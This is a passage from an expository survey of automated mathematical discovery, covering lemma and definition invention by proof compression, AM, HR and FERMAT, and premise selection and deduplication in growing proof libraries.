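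The human library has a size of 2,302 for the same theorems, so the program's version was about 30% larger. But 34% of the formulas its lemmas proved were also in Metamath, which is good evidence that compression can recover some of the lemmas people chose. It isn't evidence of discovery from axioms, because the expanded proofs came from people who already had those lemmas and had organized their arguments around them.

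The program did better when it started from the human version, reducing it from 2,302 to 1,831. On the larger part of the library, it worked through the topics separately, taking up to five days on each, and reduced the total size by 7%. The reductions ranged from 4% for basic algebraic structures to 30% for one area of set theory. To do this, the program increased the number of library entries by 40%, from 26,720 to 37,482. For a prover that has to choose among the entries at every step, the harm from the extra entries could easily outweigh the benefit of the smaller total size.

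Most of the new lemmas with the highest save-values combine two existing theorems. One, with a save-value of 2,209, is that a number in an open interval is a real number. Another is that a set strictly larger than another set isn't empty. People might well want to add such lemmas to save typing, but they would hardly call them new mathematics.

### Lemmas and definitions from a single proof

Compression can also add lemmas to a proof that has none. Logicians call this cut introduction, because it reverses cut elimination. Two of the premises in Boolos's problem give a simple example: d(e) holds, and if d(x) holds, then d(s(x)) holds. If we read e as 1 and s as "add one", a direct proof of d(10) applies the second premise nine times, once for each x from 1 to 9.

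The method lists these nine values and looks for a shorter way to generate them, such as y, y + 1 and y + 2 for y = 1, 4 and 7. This suggests the lemma "if d(x), then d(x + 3)". Proving the lemma takes three applications of the premise, and applying the lemma three times gives d(10), so the proof needs six applications instead of nine. With 100 values, a single lemma reduces the number of applications to 20, and further lemmas can reduce it more.

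Unlike a repeated stretch of proof, this lemma doesn't appear in the original proof, which only moves from one particular number to the next. Cut introduction can therefore produce a more general statement than any in the proof it starts from. However, it needs a finished proof without lemmas. This means it can't help where lemmas matter most, as with Boolos's actual conclusion, because nobody could write down a lemma-free proof of it.

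Definitions can also come from finished proofs. In *Automated Proof Compression by Invention of New Definitions*, Vyskočil, Stanovský and Urban look for repeated structure in a proof's formulas rather than in its steps. Their program adds the definition that saves the most symbols, after subtracting the length of the definition itself, and rewrites the proof with it. It repeats this until no new definition saves any symbols.

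For example, suppose a formula applies a function f to a constant 100 times in a row, which takes 101 symbols. We can define g(X) as f applied ten times to X, which takes 14 symbols by their count. The formula then takes 11 symbols (ten copies of g and the constant), for a total of 25.

Vyskočil and colleagues tested the program on 7,807 proofs that the automated prover E had found for problems in TPTP, a standard collection for testing provers. It finished compressing 4,890 of them within a minute each. The median proof shrank by 19%, and 135 shrank by more than half. In the most successful case, a proof about software shrank from 2,277 symbols to 420.

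Some of the definitions were real concepts. In proofs about loops, which are like groups except that multiplication need not be associative, the program first defined the right inverse of an element and soon afterwards the left inverse. But Vyskočil and colleagues found that most of its definitions had little mathematical meaning. In one algebra proof, its only definition was a name for "A equals B times C". The name applied to about two thirds of the lines and shortened the proof from 726 symbols to 705, but it would not help anyone understand the argument.

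### What past proofs leave out

A definition like that shows a general problem with using compression to choose what to keep. Compression measures how often old proofs share a pattern and how much writing the pattern saves, but a concept can be valuable because of what it makes possible next. In Boolos's problem, for example, the provers needed the definitions of "inductive" and p to find the proof, but the definitions do little to shorten it, so they would get a low compression score. Compression would also have suggested them too late, because there was no proof to compress until the definitions existed.

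People evidently don't choose library entries by compression alone. Wernhard and Zombori found that 12% of the Metamath theorems that other proofs cite have a negative save-value, meaning the library would be smaller without them, and another 10% make no difference to its size. Some of these probably divide a long proof into parts that a reader can follow.

The experiments in *REFACTOR* suggest that learning from human choices can work better than choosing frequent patterns. The system takes a human proof, replaces one of the theorems it cites with that theorem's own proof, and trains a neural network to mark the inserted part. On theorems it had not seen in training, the network marked exactly the right part 19.6% of the time. A compression method similar to that of Vyskočil and colleagues, adapted to the same task, did so 1.7% of the time.

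The network's lemmas also helped a prover more than the compression method's did. With the original Metamath library, the prover found proofs for 557 of 2,720 test theorems. Lemmas from the compression method raised this to 566, and lemmas from the network raised it to 632. The network's lemmas also made the library considerably smaller, although the network wasn't trained to compress. Good lemmas may therefore tend to compress proofs, even if the patterns that compress proofs often make poor lemmas. However, the comparison covers only one version of the compression approach. A prover that starts from axioms also couldn't use the network's method, because it has no human choices to learn from.

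### Testing compression on unseen proofs

One way to address the worry about past proofs is to measure compression on proofs that weren't used to choose the patterns. Xin, Xin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving*. Their system, TacMiner, learns tactics from human proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq.

Peano's method looks for steps that occur next to each other in the same order, but people often write the same argument in different orders. TacMiner instead builds a graph that links each step to the earlier steps whose results it uses. If one proof simplifies an assumption and immediately rewrites the goal with it, and another takes two unrelated steps in between, both graphs contain the same link. TacMiner looks for pieces that several graphs share, and checks that it can turn each one into a tactic without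 breaking the proofs.

Xin and colleagues collected 918 proofs from a textbook, a verified compiler, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, and work on reasoning about programs. They had TacMiner learn tactics from 65% of the proofs and measured how much those tactics shortened the rest. The unseen proofs shrank by 26% overall, compared with 9% for their version of Peano's method, and by about 37% in the best area. TacMiner had therefore found patterns that also occur in proofs it hadn't learned from.

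Shorter proofs aren't necessarily easier to find, so Xin and colleagues also gave the tactics to Copra, a prover based on a language model. Copra proved 11 of 50 theorems with its usual tactics, 18 with those from Peano's method and 30 with TacMiner's. These results overstate how much the tactics would help with theorems in general, because Xin and colleagues picked theorems on which Copra could already make some progress and whose known proofs, once rewritten, used at least one of TacMiner's tactics. This selection also gave TacMiner an advantage over Peano's method.

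Unseen proofs are a weaker test of a library when the prover poses its own statements than they are for Rocq. Suppose the prover keeps producing theorems of the form T₀, "T₀ and T₀", and so on. A tactic that turns a proof of any X into a proof of "X and X" would shorten the unseen proofs as much as the ones it came from, so this worthless library would score extremely well. The test is much more informative if the unseen proofs are of statements the prover didn't choose, such as the textbook problems researchers used to test Minimo and the stack agent.

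## Inventing new definitions

Problems that the prover didn't choose can also test a definition, but only after the prover has invented it and found some use for it. Before then, there is very little evidence of whether the definition is useful.

Definitions are harder to judge than lemmas. A proof checker can certify that a lemma is true, and the effort of proving it gives a first indication of its value. Since a definition is neither true nor false, a checker can confirm only that it uses existing symbols and combines them correctly. Any name for a well-formed expression passes this test, including "even prime number", although it describes only the number 2.

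The benefits of a definition also take longer to appear. Because a definition is a conservative extension, it makes no new theorem in the old vocabulary provable. "Prime" became important because people later defined factorization and proved that every whole number above 1 has exactly one factorization into primes. A program that judged each new symbol by its immediate results might drop "prime" long before proving that theorem.

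### Abbreviations, predicates and new objects

The value of a definition depends on its purpose. An abbreviation, such as ↔ for a long formula made of arrows, only needs to save space, so the number of symbols it saves is a fair measure of its value.

A predicate divides objects into those that have a property and those that don't, as "prime" does for numbers. Formally, it is still an abbreviation, but its usefulness depends on which objects it includes, and counting symbols can't measure that. Defining "prime" to include 1 need not make the definition longer, but 2 · 3, 1 · 2 · 3 and 1 · 1 · 2 · 3 would then all be factorizations of 6 into primes, and the unique factorization theorem would be false.

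A definition can also introduce a new type of object. To get negative numbers from the natural numbers, we can let the pair (a, b) stand for a − b. The pairs (3, 5) and (0, 2) both stand for −2, so we count (a, b) and (c, d) as equal whenever a + d = b + c. Before a prover can use an operation on the new type, it has to prove that equal inputs give equal results, and a checker can detect when an operation fails this requirement. Adding pairs part by part meets it, but taking the first number in the pair does not, because that gives 3 for (3, 5) and 0 for (0, 2).

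Programs have invented many functions and predicates. The best-known program to invent a new type of object is AM, which came up with numbers in the 1970s. Researchers have argued about how much of that invention was the program's own work.

### AM and its critics

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) described a program that began with about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets, lists and the union of two sets. Each concept had slots for information such as its definition, examples and generalizations, and most of the slots were empty. AM kept a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and always did the one with the highest priority. Lenat wrote heuristics, or rules of thumb, that filled in the slots, created concepts and suggested further tasks. Tsoukalas and colleagues counted 243 heuristics.

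AM had no notion of proof. It looked for patterns in examples, stated them as conjectures and tested them on more examples.

Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, explains how it got from lists to numbers:

1. Lenat supplied a test for whether two lists are equal.
2. AM relaxed this into a test for whether two lists have the same size.
3. A heuristic called CANONIZE produced a function that turns any two lists of the same size into equal lists. It replaces every element with the symbol T, so (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both become (T, T, T).
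4. The lists that contain only T became a new concept, which Lenat named "Numbers".
5. AM restricted its existing operations to these lists, which gave it arithmetic. Joining (T, T) and (T, T, T), for example, amounts to adding 2 and 3.

AM later found that some numbers have exactly two factors, and it grouped them into a new concept, the primes. It then restricted addition to primes, examined the results, and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture.

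Lenat's own accounts of AM's success differ. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reports that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour. *Evaluating AM* (1976), a draft chapter of Lenat's thesis, counts about a hundred new concepts. At least fifty were reasonable to explore, and about a dozen of those were significant. The chapter is the better guide because it also describes AM's failures.

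Some of the definitions AM invented were valid but useless. One was an operation that checks whether two sets are equal and inserts the answer, true or false, into a third set. Another came from composing the operation "compose" with itself and then composing the result with itself. AM spent less time on its bad concepts, averaging 1.5 tasks on each, about half as many as on the good ones.

It also surprised Lenat by studying numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat thought this a waste of time compared with studying primes, but the numbers turned out to have a regular pattern of prime factors, which the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had found in 1915.

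AM stalled after two big steps, from sets to numbers and from numbers to primes and divisibility. *Evaluating AM* attributes the stall to AM's heuristics. Lenat had written specific heuristics for the starting concepts, but AM could not create good ones for the concepts it invented, so for numbers it often had to fall back on heuristics about objects in general.

The most serious dispute was over how AM achieved its successes. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued in a case study that the program's techniques remained somewhat obscure despite its impressive performance. Lenat himself said that the published heuristics did not correspond one to one with the code, and that the code had about 150 rules, some of them very large. Readers who can't tell exactly what a rule does can't tell whether it is a general method of discovery or instructions for making one particular discovery.

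Haase's analysis of CANONIZE suggests that this was a real problem. AM used CANONIZE only once, to get from lists to numbers. The heuristic could recognize only a few simple ways of changing a list, such as reordering its elements or deleting one, and the lists of Ts had no further structure for it to work on. Lenat also supplied much of their meaning by calling them "Numbers". Haase concludes that a discovery program needs closure, meaning that it must be able to form new concepts from the ones it has already formed. Haase's program Cyrano was designed to form the class of all five-element lists instead of a single standard list, so that a later step could group such classes again.

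In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown accepted that much of AM's success came from how it represented concepts. AM wrote them as short programs in Lisp, a programming language with mathematical roots, so a small change to one program often gave another meaningful function. For example, making both inputs of multiplication the same turns it into squaring. In a language less suited to mathematics, most small changes would produce nonsense. Lenat and Brown also agreed that AM's main limitation was its inability to find new heuristics, a task that proved much harder than Lenat had expected when he designed its successor, Eurisko.

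This explanation is convincing, but it makes AM weaker evidence of discovery. People chose the language in which AM expressed concepts, and that choice also determined which concepts it could reach in a few steps.

### HR's production rules

*Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics*, by Colton, Bundy and Walsh, makes these choices much easier to see. It describes HR, a program that replaces AM's many heuristics with eight production rules. Each rule is a fixed operation that builds a new concept from one or two old ones. HR also uses a theorem prover to prove some of its conjectures.

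HR stores a concept as a definition together with a table of examples. In group theory, it starts with a table of triples for which a · b = c. Three rules lead from there to the concept of an Abelian group, in which the order of multiplication makes no difference:

1. "Conjunct" joins two conditions: a · b = c and b · a = c.
2. "Exists" removes c: there is some c for which both conditions hold, so a and b give the same product in either order.
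3. "Forall" removes a and b: this is true of every a and b in the group.

HR can begin with only the axioms. It gives them to MACE, a program that searches for small structures that satisfy a set of axioms. MACE first finds the group with one element. HR takes the operation, identity and inverses from this group and starts applying its rules to them.

Whenever two concepts have the same table, HR conjectures that their definitions are equivalent. Many of these conjectures are false because HR has so few examples. One false conjecture is that all groups are Abelian. HR passes it to the prover OTTER, which fails to prove it, and then to MACE, which finds a counterexample with six elements. HR adds this group to its tables, so each refuted conjecture gives it an example unlike those it already had.

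HR decides which concepts to build on by scoring them with functions called interestingness measures. A concept scores well if it has a small table, takes few steps to construct, or sorts the known groups in a way that few other concepts do. HR also scores theorems and can pass those scores on to the concepts in them. A theorem scores well if its proof is long or if the two definitions it connects share little of their construction.

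Colton and colleagues compared this guided search with a random one in two-hour sessions. The table shows the averages for the theorems HR proved. Surprisingness is the number of concepts used to construct one side of a theorem but not the other.

| Subject | Proof length, guided | Proof length, random | Surprisingness, guided | Surprisingness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 13.6 | 8.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
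| Quasigroups | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Robbins algebras | 28.1 | 14.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The guided search found theorems with longer proofs, partly because it rewarded them. It also rewarded surprisingness, but random search scored higher on that measure in all three subjects. The guided search concentrates on a few promising concepts, so it has fewer chances to connect distant ones. A single score for interest can therefore hide a conflict between the qualities it combines.

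In a separate test, HR reinvented nine of 20 concepts from a group theory textbook. Seven of the 11 it missed needed better handling of subgroups, which are groups inside other groups. One was the quotient group, whose elements are sets of elements of the original group. This suggests that HR's rules work well for making predicates and functions but less well for making new types of object.

HR's best-known invention is a concept in number theory, the numbers that are divisible by the number of their divisors, such as 12, which has six. Colton and colleagues at first believed the concept was new, but later found that two mathematicians had defined it in 1990. The rediscovery is still good evidence for the method, since nobody had given HR this concept as a target and people had independently thought it worth studying.

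### From "add one" to prime numbers

FERMAT, an environment built by Tsoukalas and colleagues, turns this kind of search into a reinforcement learning problem. It stores a theory as a graph whose nodes are definitions, conjectures and theorems. When a rule makes a new node, FERMAT links it to the nodes the rule used. Each node has a formal definition, a Python function that tests particular cases when it can, and lists of examples and non-examples.

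These are the nine rules for making definitions, with examples from arithmetic:

| Rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compose | Feeds one function into another, or joins two predicates with "and" | From "x is even" and "x is prime" to "x is an even prime" |
| Exists | Adds "there is some" | From x · z = y to "x divides y" |
| ForAll | Adds "for every" | From "x divides y" to "x divides every number" |
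| MapIterate | Repeats an operation n times | From "add one" to addition |
| Match | Makes inputs equal | From x · y to x · x |
| Specialize | Fixes an input or an output | From "x divides y" to "2 divides y" |
| Negate | Adds "not" | From "x divides y" to "x does not divide y" |
| Size | Counts the cases that satisfy a predicate | From "x divides y" to the number of divisors of y |
| Constant | Turns a stored example into a named constant | From an example of an even number to the constant 4 |

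Four more rules conjecture that one predicate implies another, that two definitions are equivalent, that nothing satisfies a predicate, or that only the members of a particular finite set satisfy it. FERMAT gives each conjecture to Z3, an existing automated solver for logic and arithmetic, which has up to two seconds to prove it or find a counterexample. Because Z3 doesn't learn, any improvement must come from better choices about what to define and conjecture.

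In its barest setting, FERMAT starts with zero, equality and the successor function, which adds one. Here is one way to get from there to the primes:

| Rule | Applied to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MapIterate | successor | x + n, which adds one to x n times |
| MapIterate, starting from 0 | addition | x · n, which adds x to 0 n times |
| Exists | multiplication | "x divides y": there is some z for which x · z = y |
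| Size | "x divides y" | the number of divisors of y |
| Specialize, with output 2 | the number of divisors | "y has exactly two divisors", so y is prime |

The last step needs the constant 2, which takes two more uses of Specialize (the successor of 0 is 1, and the successor of 1 is 2). The whole route therefore has seven steps.

The usual definition of a prime, a number n greater than 1 for which every k that divides n is equal to 1 or n, is harder to reach. FERMAT has no rule for "or", so it has to build "k = 1 or k = n" as "it is not the case that k ≠ 1 and k ≠ n". One route to this definition takes seven steps from "divides", while the version that counts divisors takes two once the constant 2 is available. The rule Size, which HR also has, therefore makes primes much easier to find. As with AM's Lisp programs, people decided which concepts would be close to the starting point.

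### Evolving a measure of interest

Even a short sequence of steps is hard to find when each step has many options. FERMAT's search policy uses an interestingness measure twice. It first picks existing definitions to work on, favoring those with high scores, and tries some of the possible actions on them. It then chooses among these actions by the scores of the nodes they would create.

Tsoukalas and colleagues use a system called EvoAbstract to search for a good measure instead of writing one by hand. Each candidate is a short Python program that takes a node and the current graph and returns a number between 0 and 1. The program can use information such as how many steps it took to construct the node, how many later nodes depend on it, and how many examples it has.

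EvoAbstract evolves these programs in four separate populations. In each of 64 rounds, the language model GPT-4o-mini reads some of the best programs in one population and writes new ones. Each new program guides 16 runs of FERMAT, and the system scores it by the number of target concepts those runs reach. Every eight rounds, the model also looks for useful pieces of code in the successful programs and stores them as functions that later programs can use. Without this step, EvoAbstract would be essentially the same as FunSearch, an earlier method.

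The targets for number theory are 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures, most of them from an introductory textbook. Another 67 targets are for a finite field with 27 elements, a small number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Tsoukalas and colleagues tested measures in 64 episodes of 60 seconds each. The table shows the average number of targets reached per episode. For FunSearch and EvoAbstract, the figures average the results of the best program from each of four runs.

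| Measure that guides the search | Start: zero, successor, equality | Start: basic arithmetic | Start: finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR: novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| HR: parsimony (few inputs) | 4.94 | 4.85 | 2.56 |
| HR: applicability (many examples) | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| HR: comprehensibility (few steps) | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| HR measures with equal weights | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
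| GPT-4o, average of 64 programs | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best program | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

When the search starts from the most minimal set of concepts, the evolved measures do only a little better than simply preferring concepts that take few steps to build. Their advantage is much larger when the search starts from basic arithmetic, where they reach more than twice as many targets as any other measure. Without evolution, GPT-4o's programs do poorly because they often reward long constructions and nodes with many links, which leads to increasingly convoluted concepts.

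The best program EvoAbstract found for the most minimal starting point is a weighted sum of ten scores. They include how much a concept depends on others and others depend on it, how evenly its cases divide into examples and non-examples, and how many different rules were used to construct it. Several resemble HR's measures. The program also multiplies the scores of concepts by 1.3 and those of conjectures by 1.2. It is easy to read, but it's hard to find in it a theory of what makes mathematics interesting.

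Storing pieces of code had mixed results. In two of the three settings, EvoAbstract improved faster than FunSearch at first but then levelled off and finished behind it. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute this to the language model repeatedly building programs from the stored functions, which made it harder to produce anything different. Past success had too much influence on EvoAbstract's library, much as a prover's early lemmas can determine which lemmas it uses later.

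This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is too small to confirm it. In the arithmetic setting, EvoAbstract finished 1.57 targets ahead of FunSearch, but the standard deviation across its four runs was 10.50. The results show that evolution helps a lot, but they don't show whether stored functions improve or worsen it.

Starting with zero, successor and equality, the program reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts divisors. It reached primes only when it started with basic arithmetic, and by then the graph was so large that the search had trouble doing anything useful with primes. If "prime" is the 200th definition in a graph, a rule with two inputs can choose from 40,000 ordered pairs of definitions, and only 399 of these include "prime". The measure would have to rate "prime" highly almost at once, before any theorems about primes exist.

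Many of the other 199 definitions may also be duplicates. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that checking every pair for equivalence would take Z3 too long. The measures made the problem worse by scoring equality too highly, which led to many redundant or empty statements. The search rarely found the theorems and conjectures on the target list. In the finite field, for instance, it defined the operation of adding an element to itself three times but did not conjecture that the result is always zero.

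### Why this is guided rediscovery

EvoAbstract uses the target list to choose which programs survive, and Tsoukalas and colleagues then test the survivors on the same list. A measure can therefore do well by fitting the conventions of one textbook. A fairer test would evolve a measure on some areas of number theory and check whether it finds the important concepts in another.

The scores also overstate the number of separate ideas. The list contains some concepts in more than one form, so that the search gets credit whichever way it reaches them. For example, one version of "even" comes from fixing the divisor at 2, and another from checking whether the number is twice some number.

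People also wrote the production rules, and Tsoukalas and colleagues say that inventing new rules automatically is an open problem. A similar problem stopped AM, which could add concepts but not new ways of working with them.

FERMAT is a good tool for studying search because its starting point, rules and targets are all explicit. But people chose all three, so its results are rediscoveries made under human guidance.

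### A concept that nobody rewarded

In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the target concepts from the reward. They used the history of Leonhard Euler's 1758 conjecture that V − E + F is always 2 for a polyhedron with V corners, E edges and F faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid picture frame, which has a hole through it, gives 0. The explanation for this difference eventually led to homology, a way of using algebra to count holes.

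The system works with many surfaces cut into triangles. Each surface is described by two matrices, one recording which corners each edge joins and the other which edges surround each triangle. The system receives the dimensions of these matrices, their ranks (the number of independent columns) and their nullities (the number of columns minus the rank). It can combine these numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication, equality and basic logic.

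The researchers hoped for a concept called b₁, which is the nullity of the first matrix minus the rank of the second. For a sphere made of four triangles, this is 3 − 3 = 0. For a doughnut surface made of 14 triangles, it is 15 − 13 = 2, which is twice the number of holes.

Two agents learn by competing. The conjecturing agent controls a program that searches for formulas that fit the data. It gets its main reward when a prover proves one of its statements, and a small reward for longer statements. The skeptical agent controls how much weight each surface has in the data, and loses when the conjecturing agent succeeds. Simple checks exclude trivial statements. Neither agent gets a reward specifically for using V − E + F or b₁.

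To see which parts of the system mattered, Aggarwal and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the results for data consisting of spheres and doughnut surfaces:

| Version | Statements using V − E + F | Statements using b₁ | Proved statements using either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.5% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| No reward for proofs | 2.4% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| No skeptical agent | 2.4% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
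| Formula search alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the full system connected the two concepts in a meaningful statement. Rewarding proofs made almost no difference to how often the system used V − E + F, which Euler had also found by looking at examples, but it made much more difference to how often the system used b₁.

A short calculation suggests why. Let r₁ and n₁ be the rank and nullity of the first matrix, and r₂ the rank of the second. For these surfaces, V = r₁ + 1, E = r₁ + n₁ and F = r₂ + 1. So

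V − E + F = 2 − (n₁ − r₂) = 2 − b₁

The combination n₁ − r₂ is what remains when r₁ cancels out. Rewarding an agent for provable statements about V − E + F therefore encourages it to use this combination, even if nobody has labelled b₁ as important.

This is better evidence of concept invention than FERMAT's scores, because the researchers used the human concepts only to judge the results. But they also made the discovery much easier by supplying ranks and nullities as the basic vocabulary, so the system needed only one subtraction to define b₁. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that seeing how linear algebra could describe shapes was itself a breakthrough, and that their experiment can't fully control for it. They also chose the surfaces and some of the facts available to the prover. The full system still completed the task in a harder version with disconnected surfaces and fewer of these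 facts.

The experiment also doesn't extend the system's language. Within a single statement, the system can use a formula it has found as a building block, but it doesn't close the cycle, in Haase's terms, by keeping b₁ as a new symbol from which to build further concepts.

### What could replace the target list

Provability can't be the only signal that a conjecture is worthwhile, because there are endless trivial theorems of the form "T and T". In the experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, the data, the skeptical agent and the checks for trivial statements kept the conjectures from becoming worthless.

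Classification gives a program a more definite purpose, because it determines when a set of concepts is good enough, but not which concepts to use. According to an early paper on the program HR, it invented concepts to classify groups up to isomorphism, which means treating two groups as the same if they differ only in the names of their elements. McAllester's MathZero proposal applies a similar idea to mathematics in general.

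HR defined a function that counts the triples (a, b, c) in a group for which a · b = c and b · c = a. The two groups with four elements have 8 and 16 such triples, and the two with six elements have 12 and 18. No two of the eight groups with up to six elements have the same count. Colton and colleagues, who designed HR, had not expected such a simple function to distinguish them all. Still, somebody has to decide what is worth classifying, and a concept that separates small groups may be no use for larger ones.

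A more general signal would be the effect of a definition on later proofs. One could give two copies of a prover the same problems and computing time, but let only one use the definition. The problems should be stated in the old vocabulary, so that both copies can attempt them and the prover can't raise its score by posing easy questions about its own new symbol. Since the new symbol also adds options to the search, the comparison would reflect any slowdown it causes as well as its benefit.

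Such a test would have to allow for concepts that take time to become useful. "Prime" may not help a prover until it also has factorization, so the test should give some of the credit for later successes to the definitions they depend on. Counting how many later concepts use a definition, as one of HR's measures does in FERMAT, is not enough, because a program can easily build one worthless concept on another, as AM did by composing "compose" with itself.

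Boolos's problem about f(5, 5) would be a demanding test. People had to supply two definitions for it, "inductive" and p. A program that invented both could be judged by whether it found the proof, so nobody would have to decide whether the concepts were interesting. But a reward for finding the proof would not help the program along the way. The definition of p uses "inductive", so the program would have to invent "inductive" first and keep it before any proof suggested that it was useful.

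## Growing a library without making it unsearchable

A prover that keeps lemmas and definitions before it is clear whether they are useful will soon have a large library. Each extra entry adds work to a blind search, as A → A did for the stack agent.

Just finding the entries that apply takes time. The stack agent of Ota and colleagues ends up with 42 actions, so its policy can give each one a probability at every step. *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues, 2019) uses a HOL Light library in which the prover has, on average, about 10,000 earlier theorems to choose from at each step. Many steps use several theorems at once, and there are about 167 billion ways to choose three.

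Near-duplicates make it harder for a prover to choose a useful theorem. If it looks at the 20 entries that seem most relevant and 15 of them are versions of one theorem, it has only six different theorems to choose from.

The policy also becomes outdated as the library grows. A network with 42 outputs can't select a 43rd action, and its training included no examples of when that action would help.

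Finally, entries depend on each other. If someone changes the definition of "prime" to include 1, every proof that relies on unique factorization fails. Even adding an entry can break an old proof. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Lean's simplifier, which applies the library's simplification lemmas. A new lemma can make it simplify a formula further than before, and the next step of an old proof may then no longer work on the result.

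### Premise selection without human proofs

A proof step's premises are the library entries it uses, and premise selection means choosing a few promising ones for the current goal. Provers usually learn to do this from human proofs, which show the premises that worked. A prover that starts from axioms has only its own proofs to learn from, and it needs good premises to find those proofs.

Bansal and colleagues showed how serious this problem is and found a way around it. Their network scores every available premise against the goal and passes the highest-scoring ones to a tactic. Up to 2,000 provers worked in parallel on 10,214 training theorems, and the network trained on the proofs they found. Without human proofs, training soon stalled because the provers stopped proving anything new, and the final network proved only 7.0% of 3,225 theorems it had not trained on.

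The solution was to mix in premises chosen by tf-idf, a formula from document search. Two statements count as similar if they share rare symbols. If n of the N theorems in a library contain a symbol, the symbol gets the weight log(N/n). In a library of 10,000 theorems, a symbol that appears in half of them has a weight of 0.7, and one that appears in only ten has a weight of 6.9.

This guide is crude, since in a test on human proofs the 128 best matches included only 31% of the premises people had used. But it gave the network enough new proofs to keep learning. The final network proved 56.3% of the theorems. A version that also learned from human proofs proved 59.9%, and the best network that only imitated human proofs proved 50%.

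Rough guesses at which premises to use can work because tactics often ignore a few they don't need. When Bansal and colleagues added random premises to successful steps, an automated tactic called MESON still succeeded 97% of the time with four extra premises, but only 53% with 16 and 6% with 32. The system therefore reran each successful step, removing premises one at a time to see which mattered. It trained on those and taught the network to give the others lower scores.

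This is strong evidence that a prover can learn premise selection without human proofs. However, people had written the statements and definitions, which helps tf-idf because people name important concepts. In the stack agent's system, every theorem contains →, so its weight is log 1 = 0. The only other symbol, apart from letters, is ⊥, so tf-idf has almost no symbols for telling theorems apart. A prover that invented its own definitions would have more symbols to search by, so good definitions could make its library easier to search as well as shorten its proofs.

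### Retrieval by embedding

Newer systems often search by embedding. A network turns each statement into a list of numbers (its embedding) so that similar statements get similar numbers. The prover then looks up the library entries whose embeddings are closest to the goal's. This is fast because the system can compute the library's embeddings in advance.

But theorems with similar statements don't always help prove each other. *TheoremGraph* (2026) points out that theorems about the same objects often have similar embeddings, while the proof of one may depend on a tool from elsewhere. In Boolos's problem, an extreme case, the conclusion mentions only d, f, s and e, but the short proof needs facts about inductive sets.

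Embeddings also go out of date. *LeanAgent* (2024) describes a prover that works through a series of Lean projects. After each new project, it trains its retrieval network on the new material, then recomputes the embeddings of all the premises, a step that takes longer as the library grows.

LeanAgent starts with a pretrained network that has learned from Mathlib. A prover without pretraining would have to learn its own embeddings. It could train them on records of which library entries its proofs used. These records may be better training data than similarity of wording because they show what the proofs depended on.

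### Finding duplicates

Even carefully edited libraries contain duplicates. *Hashing Theorems Modulo Rewrites and Binder Permutation Enables Equivalence Search* (Leßmann, Henniger and colleagues, 2026) checked 286,264 statements from Mathlib and two more basic Lean libraries and found 1,747 redundant proofs. Its automatic labels marked about half of these as deliberate. Machines can produce duplicates much faster. Removing them from the output of the *ProofEvolve* system (2026) reduced 20,554 theorems to 10,968.

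No program can decide in every case whether two statements are equivalent, since this is as hard as proving arbitrary theorems. Leßmann and colleagues therefore look only for superficial differences, such as those between these two statements about natural numbers:

- For all m and n, if 0 < n, then if m divides n, m ≤ n.
- For all n and m, if n = m · k for some k and 0 < n, then m ≤ n.

Their tool replaces "m divides n" with its definition and uses eight rewriting rules to split each statement into a list of variables, assumptions and conclusions. The lists for the two statements are the same except for their order. To avoid comparing every pair of statements in the library, the tool gives each one a signature that doesn't depend on order, and compares only statements with the same signature. It then builds a formal proof that the two statements are equivalent, without using the proof of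 either one.

The search took about half an hour on a rented server. Mathlib's own duplicate checker, which doesn't expand definitions or look for equations written the other way round, missed 1,020 of the 1,742 independent pairs that the tool found.

A prover that starts from axioms could use such a tool immediately because the tool's rules are fixed and need no training. But the rules would have to suit the formal system. The stack agent's lemma ¬A → (A → B) and the textbook theorem A → (¬A → B) differ only in the order of their assumptions, so this tool would treat them as duplicates. Swapping two assumptions is trivial in Lean, but in the stack agent's system, the proof shown earlier needs seven actions and a second lemma to get from one theorem to the other. A prover should therefore merge two theorems only if it can easily derive each from the other.

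### Using new entries without starting again

Ota and colleagues train a new policy after every expansion of the library, which is practical with 38 lemmas but wasteful with thousands. *Graph2Tac* (Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues, 2024) avoids this retraining by representing new concepts in terms of old ones.

Their network, which works in Rocq, learns a list of numbers to represent each definition and theorem in its training data. It also learns to compute these numbers from the contents of a definition or the statement of a theorem, so it can represent a new definition using the concepts inside it and use that definition straight away. If one new definition depends on another, the network processes the other one first. Computing representations this way raised the share of test theorems the network proved from 17.4% to 26.1%.

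Blaauwbroek and colleagues also tested a program that searches the 1,000 most recent proof steps for situations like the current one and suggests the tactics used there. It needs no training and proved 25.8% of the theorems, compared with 15.0% for a version limited to proofs in the training data. The two methods together proved 33.2%, so they seem to learn different things.

Neither method requires human proofs, but these results depend on them. The network trained on human proofs, and the second method works because nearby theorems in a human library often have similar proofs. This might also be true of a library that a prover builds itself, particularly if it develops one topic at a time.

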